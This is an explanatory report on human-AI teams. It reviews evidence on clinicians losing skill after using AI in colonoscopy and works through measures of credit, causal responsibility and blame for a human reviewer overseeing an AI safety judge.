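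Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

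This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes may explain the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The later group of patients was also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways.

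Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile with a serious loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Even with the AI switched on, the later detection rate was 25.3 percent, below the original rate without it. The patients or working conditions may have changed, although a loss of skill greater than the AI's help could also explain this.

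If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention is a more likely reason than disuse. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot how to spot adenomas within months while practising regularly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI.

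A newer study from Norway looked at what happens after doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

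| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, and the trainees' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect found in Poland may be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days.

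The Norwegian study does not settle whether using AI causes deskilling. It also lacked a comparison group without AI, so ordinary improvement with experience over about two years of examinations could have hidden some deskilling among the trainees. For the experienced doctors, the interval is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. These doctors also did not benefit from the AI when they had it, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

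The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which likewise found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even improved. But the study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

The evidence therefore supports short-lived harm to unaided work better than it supports lasting deskilling. But the studies of doctors don't test Bainbridge's fear very directly, because an endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and looks at the screen, while the operators Bainbridge described might go for months without controlling anything. A reviewer who approves an AI's verdicts all day could resemble either the endoscopist or the operators, depending on how carefully the reviewer reads.

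### When the human's score goes out of date

Suppose that the unaided accuracy of the reviewer in the invented example falls from 70 to 60 percent over a year of working with the AI, while the AI stays the same. The reviewer still adopts the AI's answer in 75 percent of cases where only the AI is right, and still keeps their own answer in 30 percent of cases where only they are right.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Before deployment | A year later |
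|---|---:|---:|
| Both right when working alone | 600 | 540 |
| Only the AI right | 200 | 260 |
| Only the human right | 100 | 60 |
| Neither right | 100 | 140 |
| **Human alone, correct** | **700** | **600** |
| **AI alone, correct** | **800** | **800** |
| **Team, correct** | **780** | **753** |
| AI's 200 errors that the human corrects when working alone | 100 | 60 |
| AI's 200 errors that the team corrects | 30 | 18 |

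The team has become worse, but the AI now appears to help more. The team used to score 8 percentage points higher than the human alone, and it now scores 15.3 points higher. Much of that gap comes from the reviewer's lost skill. An employer who retested only the team and compared the result with the human's old score would wrongly conclude that the AI's help had shrunk to 5.3 points.

Which human score to use depends on what the employer wants to know. The current score of 60 percent indicates how the reviewer would perform if the AI went offline tomorrow. To decide whether introducing the AI was a good idea, the employer needs to know how well the reviewer would be doing now if it had never been introduced. The old score of 70 percent is only an estimate of that, and the scores of similar reviewers who never used the AI would provide a better one.

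A joint test can miss a reviewer's loss of skill. If the reviewer always followed the AI, the team would get 800 outputs right in both years, however much skill the reviewer had lost. The loss would show up only when the AI was unavailable. A fallback plan based on the reviewer's old score would allow for 300 errors in every 1,000 outputs, but the reviewer would now make 400. Occasional tests of the human alone are therefore still necessary.

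Testing people's unaided skill requires checking that they don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite a warning. They eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. An employer who lets people take a test at their own desks may likewise measure their performance with another AI instead of their unaided skill.

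The reviewer could work without the AI on 5 percent of the outputs, much as Bainbridge suggested for each shift. At the original accuracies, this would add about four errors per 1,000 outputs. Alternatively, the reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the AI's. This should add fewer errors, because the team can still use the AI on every case, and it gives the employer a running measure of the reviewer's own accuracy. But it takes more of the reviewer's time, and the measure may understate their skill if they try less hard because they know the AI's answer is coming.

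Suppose the AI goes offline and the reviewer passes an unsafe output that they would have caught a year earlier. The employer contributed to this mistake by designing a job that gave the reviewer no practice at catching such outputs without the AI, then relying on them to do so in an emergency. The reviewer may still seem the obvious one to blame, because they made the mistake and were the last person to handle the case. The evidence on lasting deskilling is too uncertain for the employer to have known that the skill would fade. But that evidence was reason enough to check, and a short test without the AI would have revealed the problem before anyone depended on the reviewer.

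## Measuring what each member contributes

An employer may know how well the reviewer, the AI and the team each perform and still not know how much of the team's result to credit to each member. Psychologists studied this problem in human teams long before teams included AI. Their simplest measures rate the team as a whole and give no information about individual members.

### Results and how a team reaches them

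An outcome measure scores what a team produces, such as the share of its verdicts that are right. A process measure scores how the team works, such as whether members share what they know and whether anybody checks the result. Three able people may do badly because two of them duplicated each other's work. Their score would show that something went wrong, but someone would have to watch them work to find out what.

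A good outcome can follow a bad process, for example when a reviewer approves an accurate AI's verdicts without reading them. Strength at one stage can also hide weakness at another. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, people thought of five product ideas, chose one and developed it. Pairs of colleagues without AI chose their best idea about 50 percent of the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better. Comparing only the chosen ideas would not have shown that the AI users were worse at choosing.

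Process measures have the opposite weakness, because a process that looks good may not improve the team's results. Hutchins's simulated groups, for example, did not always do better when they communicated more. A researcher therefore has to check that a process measure predicts results before using it to judge a team.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five, which worked on tasks such as puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. They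 called the common factor "c", for collective intelligence, and found that it was not strongly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher on c when their members were good at recognising emotions, when they shared the talking more evenly and when they included more women.

If c exists, an employer can't assemble the best team just by hiring the people with the best individual scores. But later evidence for c is weaker than the original studies suggested. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a further task, so c accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. Most of the studies had not controlled for members' individual intelligence. In the five samples that allowed a comparison, individual intelligence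 was an even weaker predictor of group performance, with a correlation of 0.06. *High-performing teams* points out that five samples are too few for a reliable estimate, and that Rowe and colleagues thought it premature to call c the better predictor. It also cites a review that found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. On tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflict, a group could be good at one and bad at another.

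Even a reliable c score would measure the group as a whole, so an employer could not use it to tell whether one member was responsible for the group's success.

### People who make their teams better

To isolate one person's effect, researchers can move that person between teams. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, did this with 255 people:

1. They tested each person alone on memory, pattern puzzles and a task that involved finding the highest value of an unknown function.
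2. They randomly formed teams of three, each with one stronger, one middling and one weaker member, and gave the teams similar tasks. Each person worked in up to four teams.
3. They predicted each team's score from its members' individual scores, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score.
4. They averaged these differences over all the teams a person had joined. The result is that person's team player index.

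Rotating people between teams is essential. If one team does better than predicted, any of its members might be the reason, or the team may have been lucky. If one member's next three teams also do better than predicted, each with different teammates, that person becomes the most likely explanation.

Some people consistently improved their teams' performance. Someone whose team player effect was one standard deviation above average raised the team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 percent as much as the same advantage in task skill. An effect this large would arise by chance in fewer than 3 percent of random allocations. Team players scored slightly higher on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.16), but they were no more intelligent than other people. Women and men were equally good team players. Teams with strong team players tended to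 use more of their allotted time, so these people may have encouraged the others to keep trying.

Someone whose skill the individual tests underestimated would also improve every team's performance, so they could look like a team player. Weidmann and Deming adjusted for this in several ways and found effects between 0.11 and 0.16. Their check on a new code-breaking task was less convincing, because teams with a higher average index did somewhat better but the planned test of this was not statistically significant. Four teams are also too few to measure one person's contribution precisely. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that team players exist than as a way for employers to identify them.

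AI may make it cheaper to find people who improve their teams. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), people led groups of AI agents as well as groups of humans. Skill at leading the agents predicted how much a leader improved human teams, with a correlation of 0.81 according to Deming's summary of the experiment (2025). The experiment used AI agents to test human leaders and did not try to measure what an AI adds to a team.

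### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated how well people solve problems alone from how well they solve them with AI. They used data from 667 people who worked on reasoning questions with and without help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, the same models as in *ChatBench*.

The method comes from item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Someone with an ability of 0 has a 50 percent chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 1. If the same person's ability with AI were 1.5, these chances would rise to 82 and 62 percent. Because the method accounts for difficulty, getting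 harder questions does not lower a person's estimated ability.

Riedl and Weidmann report on the project's website that AI help raised people's performance by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. They call this synergy, but the comparison is with people working alone, so it shows augmentation, not complementarity. The people who were best alone also did best with AI, while weaker people gained most from it. The ability to perform well alone and the ability to perform well with AI were related but distinct. People who were better at working out what others know and think, which psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but no better alone.

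An employer who chose reviewers by their unaided scores might therefore overlook some who would work well with AI. But a person's score for ability with AI also depends on which AI they used. To separate the person's contribution from the AI's, researchers would need to rotate people among many AI systems, as Weidmann and Deming rotated people among human teammates.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that comparing people with and without AI does not show where a gain comes from. A person may simply copy a better answer, or the two may produce something that neither had. They divide the information that two sources provide about a result into three types:

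- unique information, which only one source has
- redundant information, which both have
- synergistic information, which is available only when someone puts the sources together, like the two halves of a torn map

In the data from Riedl and Weidmann's study, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, where copying should not help. The people who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the others. Riedl and Rosas conclude that the people and the AI produced synergistic information together. People sometimes do better on a second try without any help, which may explain some of the improvement. The AI may also have correctly answered questions in conversation that it got wrong when tested alone, as sometimes happened in *ChatBench*. Riedl and Rosas could reply that such an answer is still a joint product if the AI needed the person's prompt to reach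 it.

A team with synergy in this sense may still not beat its better member, because it may lose more by ignoring good advice than it gains by combining what its members know. Synergy also makes credit hard to divide. If each member holds half of a map and neither half is useful alone, there is no obvious way to work out how much each member contributed to finding the treasure.

### Two ways to divide the score

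One way to measure a member's contribution is to ask how much worse the team would do without that member. This is the member's marginal contribution. In the invented example, the human scores 700 alone, the AI 800 and the team 780:

- human's marginal contribution = team − AI alone = 780 − 800 = −20
- AI's marginal contribution = team − human alone = 780 − 700 = 80

Marginal contributions need not add up to what the team achieved. These two add up to 60, although the team got 280 more outputs right than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. If two identical AI judges always gave the same verdict, each would have a marginal contribution of zero, because removing either one would leave the team's result unchanged. Each half of the torn map would have a marginal contribution equal to the whole treasure, so the two would add up to twice the treasure.

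In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a total into shares that add up to exactly that total. A member's Shapley value is the average change in the team's score when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. A two-member team has only two such orders. The calculation also needs a baseline, which is the score before anybody has joined. In the next table, the baseline is the coin toss's score of 500.

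| Order of arrival | Change when the human joins | Change when the AI joins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human first | 700 − 500 = 200 | 780 − 700 = 80 |
| AI first | 780 − 800 = −20 | 800 − 500 = 300 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 90 | 190 |

The two values add up to 280, the team's lead over the coin toss. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, a member who never changes the score gets nothing, and each member's share for two tasks combined is the sum of their shares for each task.

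The human's contribution is thus −20 by one measure and 90 by the other. The measures differ because the marginal contribution counts only what the human adds to the AI, while the Shapley value also counts what the human would add without the AI. An employer deciding whether to keep the reviewer should use the marginal contribution. Removing the reviewer would gain 20 correct outputs, so an employer who cares only about accuracy and can legally let the AI decide alone would do better without the reviewer. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing something the team has already earned, such as a payment to be split between the firm that supplied the reviewer and the firm that supplied the AI.

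The Shapley value's fairness has limits. With two members, their Shapley values always differ by the same amount as the scores they get working alone, which here is 100. Suppose the employer replaces the reviewer with the more careful one described earlier, who also scores 700 alone but brings the team to 860. The human's Shapley value rises from 90 to 130 and the AI's from 190 to 230, so the AI gets half the credit for the new reviewer's care although it has not changed. Each member's marginal contribution rises by the full improvement of 80, the human's from −20 to 60 and the AI's from 80 to 160.

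The calculation also becomes impractical for larger teams, because it requires a score for every possible combination of members. Kenwood's five members (the software, monitoring staff, school officials, principal and police) would have 32 combinations, including the empty one. Many of these make no sense, such as police responding to an alert that nobody has sent.

### Choosing a baseline

The coin toss is only one possible baseline. If nobody judges the chatbot's outputs, there may be no verdicts, and the baseline is then zero. If the company already has a simple keyword filter that judges 700 outputs correctly, it may prefer to credit the team only with its improvement over the filter.

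| What happens without the team | Baseline | Human's Shapley value | AI's Shapley value | Total to divide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody gives a verdict | 0 | 340 | 440 | 780 |
| A coin decides | 500 | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| A keyword filter decides | 700 | −10 | 90 | 80 |

The human deserves 44 percent of the credit if the baseline is zero and 32 percent if it is a coin toss. If the baseline is the filter, the human has done harm. Everyone's behaviour is the same in every row, as are the marginal contributions of −20 and 80. No experiment can show which baseline is right, because the choice depends on what the employer would otherwise have done, or on what the parties agreed to reward. The parties should choose the baseline before they see the scores, because if they are splitting a fixed payment by percentage, the human's firm will favour a low baseline and the AI's firm a high one.

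The employer must also choose what to count, such as errors or harm. In the earlier version of the example where passing an unsafe output did ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the human caused a net 20 more errors but prevented 250 units of harm.

### A human colleague or an AI

The Procter & Gamble experiment in *The Cybernetic Teammate* measured how much an AI and a human colleague each add to a person's work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees took part in one-day online workshops, where they developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how each had been produced. The next table shows each group's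 average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gain from the colleague | 0.24 | 0.02 | |

A person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Once someone had the AI, a colleague added almost nothing to average quality. For pairs, the gain from AI was too small to distinguish from chance.

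If a person working alone without AI is the baseline, the Shapley values are about 0.13 for the colleague and 0.26 for the AI. The AI would get two thirds of the credit for the improvement, although the estimates are imprecise. The researchers instead divided up the gain that individuals got from AI. Since pairs gained about 40 percent as much, they suggested that 40 percent of an individual's gain came from help that pairs could also use, and 60 percent from the AI doing what a colleague would have done. They call this split indicative, because pairs and individuals used the AI differently.

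The colleague mattered more for the best proposals. About 15 percent of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8 percent from individuals with AI and 6 percent from individuals without it. The difference between the two groups with AI was just short of statistically significant. A company that develops only its best few ideas might still have reason to pay for the colleague.

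The experiment had no AI-only group, so it cannot show what people added to the AI's work. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI, and GPT-4 might have done as well without them. The AI users also had an hour's training in using the tool, so the 0.37 includes any benefit from that training. Their proposals were more than twice as long, which might have impressed the experts. But people without AI did not get better ratings for longer proposals, and the AI users already had better ideas before developing them.

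The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for a day. Colleagues who know each other's strengths might contribute more, and AI might too if people had more practice with it.

### Why contributions change

A member's contribution depends on the partner. In the invented example, the AI's marginal contribution rose from 80 to 153 when the reviewer's skill declined, even though the AI had not changed. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that the product's contribution had nearly doubled. At Procter & Gamble, a colleague added 0.31 standard deviations among people whose regular job included developing products, but only 0.02 among the others, perhaps because they had less to offer one another. The second estimate is too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

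A member's average contribution also depends on the mix of tasks. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues described, adding a human to the AI lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points for fake hotel reviews and raised it by 17 for birds. If the work were split evenly between the two tasks, the human's average contribution would be 6.5 points, which is wrong for both and would change with the mix.

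The same people can help or harm a team depending on how work is assigned to them. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people's marginal contribution was −1.0 points when they decided every case with the AI's help, and 1.6 points when they decided only the cases on which the AI was unsure.

How closely members work together also affects what a researcher can measure. Hughes and Habli distinguish three kinds of team, in which members contribute separately, work in sequence, or go back and forth. When a reviewer and an AI submit separate verdicts, a researcher can remove one verdict and recalculate the result. In a conversation, removing the person also removes the prompts that led to the AI's answers, so the researcher needs a new experiment to find out what the AI would have done alone.

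Even when measured under exactly the right conditions, a member's contribution is an average and doesn't describe any single case. The invented reviewer's −20 is the net result of leaving the AI's verdict unchanged on 920 outputs, correcting it on 30 and wrongly overruling it on 50. If one of these outputs harms somebody, the average can't be used to determine which group it belongs to. That requires a record of what the AI and the reviewer each did with that output.

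## Who caused a particular outcome

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer and a user gets hurt. The AI judge had called the answer safe, and the reviewer had approved it. The reviewer's average contribution of −20 doesn't measure causal responsibility, which is how much difference each verdict made to this one release.

### When either of two causes would have been enough

Under the usual test of causation, counterfactual dependence, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the company releases an answer only when the AI passes it and the reviewer approves it, both verdicts are causes of the release by this test.

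The test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome, or are more than enough together. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of a candidate who wins a vote 11–0. Changing any one vote would still leave a 10–1 victory, so by this test nobody's vote caused the result. In another of the paper's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw didn't break it.

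Chockler and Halpern use a broader test, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. An action can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it if some other things had been different. If five of the other voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. Suzy's throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown. Further conditions rule out Billy's throw as a cause, since his rock never hit the bottle.

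### Counting the changes

The number of changes this takes gives a score:

- degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. An action that isn't a cause scores 0.

| Case | k | Score for each cause | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each winning voter in an 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Each winning voter in a 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
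| An AI passes an unsafe answer and a reviewer approves it, when release needs both | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two reviewers approve it, when either approval would release it | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Unlike Shapley values, these scores need not add up to a fixed total, so the AI scoring 1 does not lower the reviewer's own score of 1. At Kenwood, the software's alert and the principal's report would each score 1 if both were needed to bring the police, and the three officials who cancelled the alert would score 0.

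The third row assumes that the reviewer would have blocked the answer if the AI had called it unsafe, which the log doesn't show. The invented reviewer adopted the AI's answer in 75 percent of the cases where only the AI was right. If the 100 outputs that both misjudged were similar to those cases, a correct AI verdict would have changed the result in about 75 of them and made no difference in the rest.

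The last row implies that a careless reviewer's score can fall even though the reviewer has behaved no better. A careless reviewer whose approval alone releases an answer scores 1, but the score falls to 1/2 if the employer adds a second careless reviewer whose approval would also be enough, and to 1/3 with a third. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often refuse to reduce a wrongdoer's responsibility just because someone else also did wrong. An employer can avoid the problem by requiring every reviewer's approval, which returns each score to 1 and should also catch more errors.

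The score also doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage and another dumping 100 on a porch that can bear only 999. They score each person at 1/2 and suggest weighting the scores by the size of the load. But removing either load would have kept the porch from collapsing, so by their formula each person scores 1, and the weights don't change that. The weights would help if either load alone could collapse the porch. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, the heavier load would score 0.9 and the lighter one 0.1.

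Some philosophers doubt that causing a single event comes in degrees at all. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) describes one of their arguments, which compares two cases where two assassins fire at once. In the first, either bullet is enough to kill, and in the second, the victim dies only because both hit. Each assassin contributes more in the second case if contribution depends on how necessary a bullet was, but more in the first if it depends on how close a bullet came to being enough by itself. The formula 1 ÷ (k + 1) measures necessity, and a measure of sufficiency would reverse the order of the last two rows in the table.

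Illari and colleagues reply that different measures can be useful for different purposes. They also cite experiments in which people rated how much each team member had caused the team's result in contests such as a cooking show. When a team needed only one high score to win, people gave each high scorer less causal credit if there were three than if there was only one. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the ratings closely. But Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility. Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation miss the differences that matter morally.

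### What the reviewer had reason to believe

A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, yet few people would blame the child. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. They calculate it by multiplying the degree of responsibility in each situation the person thought possible by the probability the person gave that situation, then adding up the results.

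They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets while the rest have blanks. Nobody knows who has the live bullets. The marksman who has them is fully responsible for the death and the other nine are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same calculation works for the reviewer. If the answer is unsafe, the reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1, because approving it was decisive. If the answer is safe, the degree is 0, because there is no harm. A reviewer who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the answer was unsafe has a degree of blame of 0.05. If the reviewer should have put the chance at 30 percent, perhaps because the AI had often failed on questions about household chemicals, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.30. If another reviewer's approval would also have released the answer, these figures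 halve to 0.025 and 0.15.

Chockler and Halpern do not say whose beliefs to use when assessing blame. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor believed, but high given what a doctor who had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure would have believed. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue for the second standard.

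An investigator can also use what people learn after the event. Suppose that spraying a field raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and the neighbour catches one. The chance that the spray made the difference is then one in three. The same reasoning applies to an employer who lets reviewers see the AI's verdicts. The invented team failed to correct 170 of the AI's errors, and the reviewer would have been right on 70 of them without seeing the AI's verdict. An investigator who knew only that a case was one of the 170 would put the chance that showing the verdict made the difference at 41 percent.

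The degree of blame depends on how likely the harm was, regardless of how bad it was or how easily the person could have avoided it. Approving an answer with a 5 percent chance of killing someone gets the same degree of blame as approving one with a 5 percent chance of being rude. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which a moral judgement would need.

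### The human's average influence

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) argue that the formula 1 ÷ (k + 1) is of limited use to designers because it applies to a known set of actions and a known result, and a system still being planned has no outcome to investigate. They instead measure the human's average share of influence over what the system does.

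Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has an entropy of zero. When the human makes the final decision after seeing the AI's verdict, the formula is

- human's share = H(final verdict, given the AI's verdict) ÷ H(final verdict)

The human's share is the uncertainty about the final verdict for someone who knows only the AI's verdict, divided by the uncertainty for someone who knows nothing about the case. If the human always copies the AI, no uncertainty remains once the AI's verdict is known, so the share is 0. If the final verdict is unrelated to the AI's, the share is 1.

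The invented reviewer overrode 8 percent of the AI's verdicts. Suppose the AI called half the outputs safe and the reviewer overrode equally many verdicts of each kind. The final verdicts then split evenly, so their entropy is one bit. Someone who knew the AI's verdict would have a 92 percent chance of guessing the final one:

- remaining uncertainty = −0.92 × log₂ 0.92 − 0.08 × log₂ 0.08 = 0.11 + 0.29 = 0.40 bits

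The human's share is therefore 0.40, which doesn't mean that the human decided 40 percent of the cases. The reviewer overrode only 8 percent of the AI's verdicts, but the share is much larger because nobody could tell from the verdicts which ones the reviewer would override. The share also depends on the direction of the overrides. In the earlier version of the example, where the cautious reviewer only changed "safe" to "unsafe", the same 80 overrides would give a share of 0.33.

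A large share of influence can do good or harm. With balanced overrides, all four reviewers in the next table have a share of 0.40.

| How the reviewer chose the 80 overrides | Correct outputs |
|---|---:|
| Overrode only wrong verdicts | 880 |
| Overrode 30 wrong and 50 right verdicts, as in the invented example | 780 |
| Overrode at random | 752 |
| Overrode only right verdicts | 720 |

The share is even stranger in extreme cases. A reviewer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. A reviewer who deliberately reversed every AI verdict would have a share of 0, because the AI's verdict would still determine the final verdict.

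An experiment in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) shows that people can have too much influence. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's classification of the item. The lengths were hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the rest, and every student worked with both a weak and a strong classifier.

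| Student's own information | Classifier | Best share for the student | Actual share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The students with weak information should have relied almost entirely on the strong classifier, which was right 87 percent of the time. Instead, their own judgment had almost half the influence on the decisions. They sorted the items only about as well as a judge who is right 84 percent of the time, which is worse than if they had followed the classifier alone.

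The human's best share of influence over the outcome falls as the AI improves. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it drops below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart. Requiring a human to make the final decision therefore doesn't guarantee that the human will have much effect. These calculations assume that the person is rational and has information unrelated to the machine's. They also assume that neither the person nor the machine changes over time, which is doubtful for people, since their skills may fade.

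In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that nobody can calculate this average share for one past event. They instead measure how much of the information behind the decision came from the human and how reasonable the decision was. In their example, a warning system whose alerts are right 72 percent of the time detects a threat. The operator's own reading suggests only a 1 percent chance of a threat. Someone who combined the two correctly would put the chance at 8 percent. The operator dismisses the warning, and the threat turns out to be real. By these measures, the human supplied 79 percent of the information, and the decision was entirely reasonable even though it was wrong.

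### Avoidable and inevitable errors

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) present a framework for assigning responsibility for individual errors to people and machines. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each part of a system depends on the others, which lets an analyst change one part and work out what would have happened. In the system they study, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. For each error, they ask what would have happened if the human had decided every case.

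| Error | Would the human alone have made it? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | Not specified | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, unflagged | Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable, flagged | Yes | Yes | The human |

Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays that either showed pneumonia or did not. They had no doctors, so a stronger neural network stood in for the human and a weaker one served as the AI. The system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI had not flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had flagged. The simulated human was therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors.

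The result for the 83 unflagged errors is surprising, because flagging them would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend it by citing a standard of responsible AI, under which an AI should always consider whether asking a human might help. These assignments therefore come from a rule about how an AI ought to behave, and the causal model only identifies which cases the rule covers.

The stand-in for the doctor never saw the weaker network's answer, so the X-ray test couldn't include people whom an AI talks out of a correct diagnosis. The invented team did have such errors. Its reviewer saw every case, so all 220 errors count as flagged:

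| Errors | Human alone | AI alone | Category | Who is responsible |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | Wrong | Avoidable | The AI and the designer |
| 50 | Wrong | Right | Inevitable | The human |
| 100 | Wrong | Wrong | Inevitable | The human |

The framework counts the 50 errors in the middle row as inevitable only because it compares the team with the human alone. The reviewer could have avoided them by accepting the AI's answer, which was right. Responsibility for the 70 errors in the top row is unclear. The formal definition assigns responsibility to the AI and the designer, but the paper's conclusion suggests that the human may be responsible for an avoidable error if the AI asked for help. For a team whose job is oversight, these errors are among the most important to attribute correctly.

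### A reviewer with ten seconds per case

Suppose the employer allows ten seconds to review an answer that takes two minutes to read. The reviewer sees nothing wrong in that time, estimates a 5 percent chance of an error and approves the answer. Someone who had read the whole answer would have estimated 30 percent. As before, approving an unsafe answer does 10 units of harm and blocking a safe one does 1.

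| Account | Result for the reviewer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | Whether blocking the answer would have stopped it |
| Degree of blame | 0.05 or 0.30 | Whether to use the reviewer's belief or that of someone with enough time |
| Average share of influence | Low if the reviewer rarely overrides the AI | How often, and in which direction, the reviewer overrides |
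| Reasonableness of the decision | 1 or 0.10 | The same choice of belief, and the units of harm |
| Avoidable or inevitable | Responsible or not | How much time the imaginary human working alone would have |

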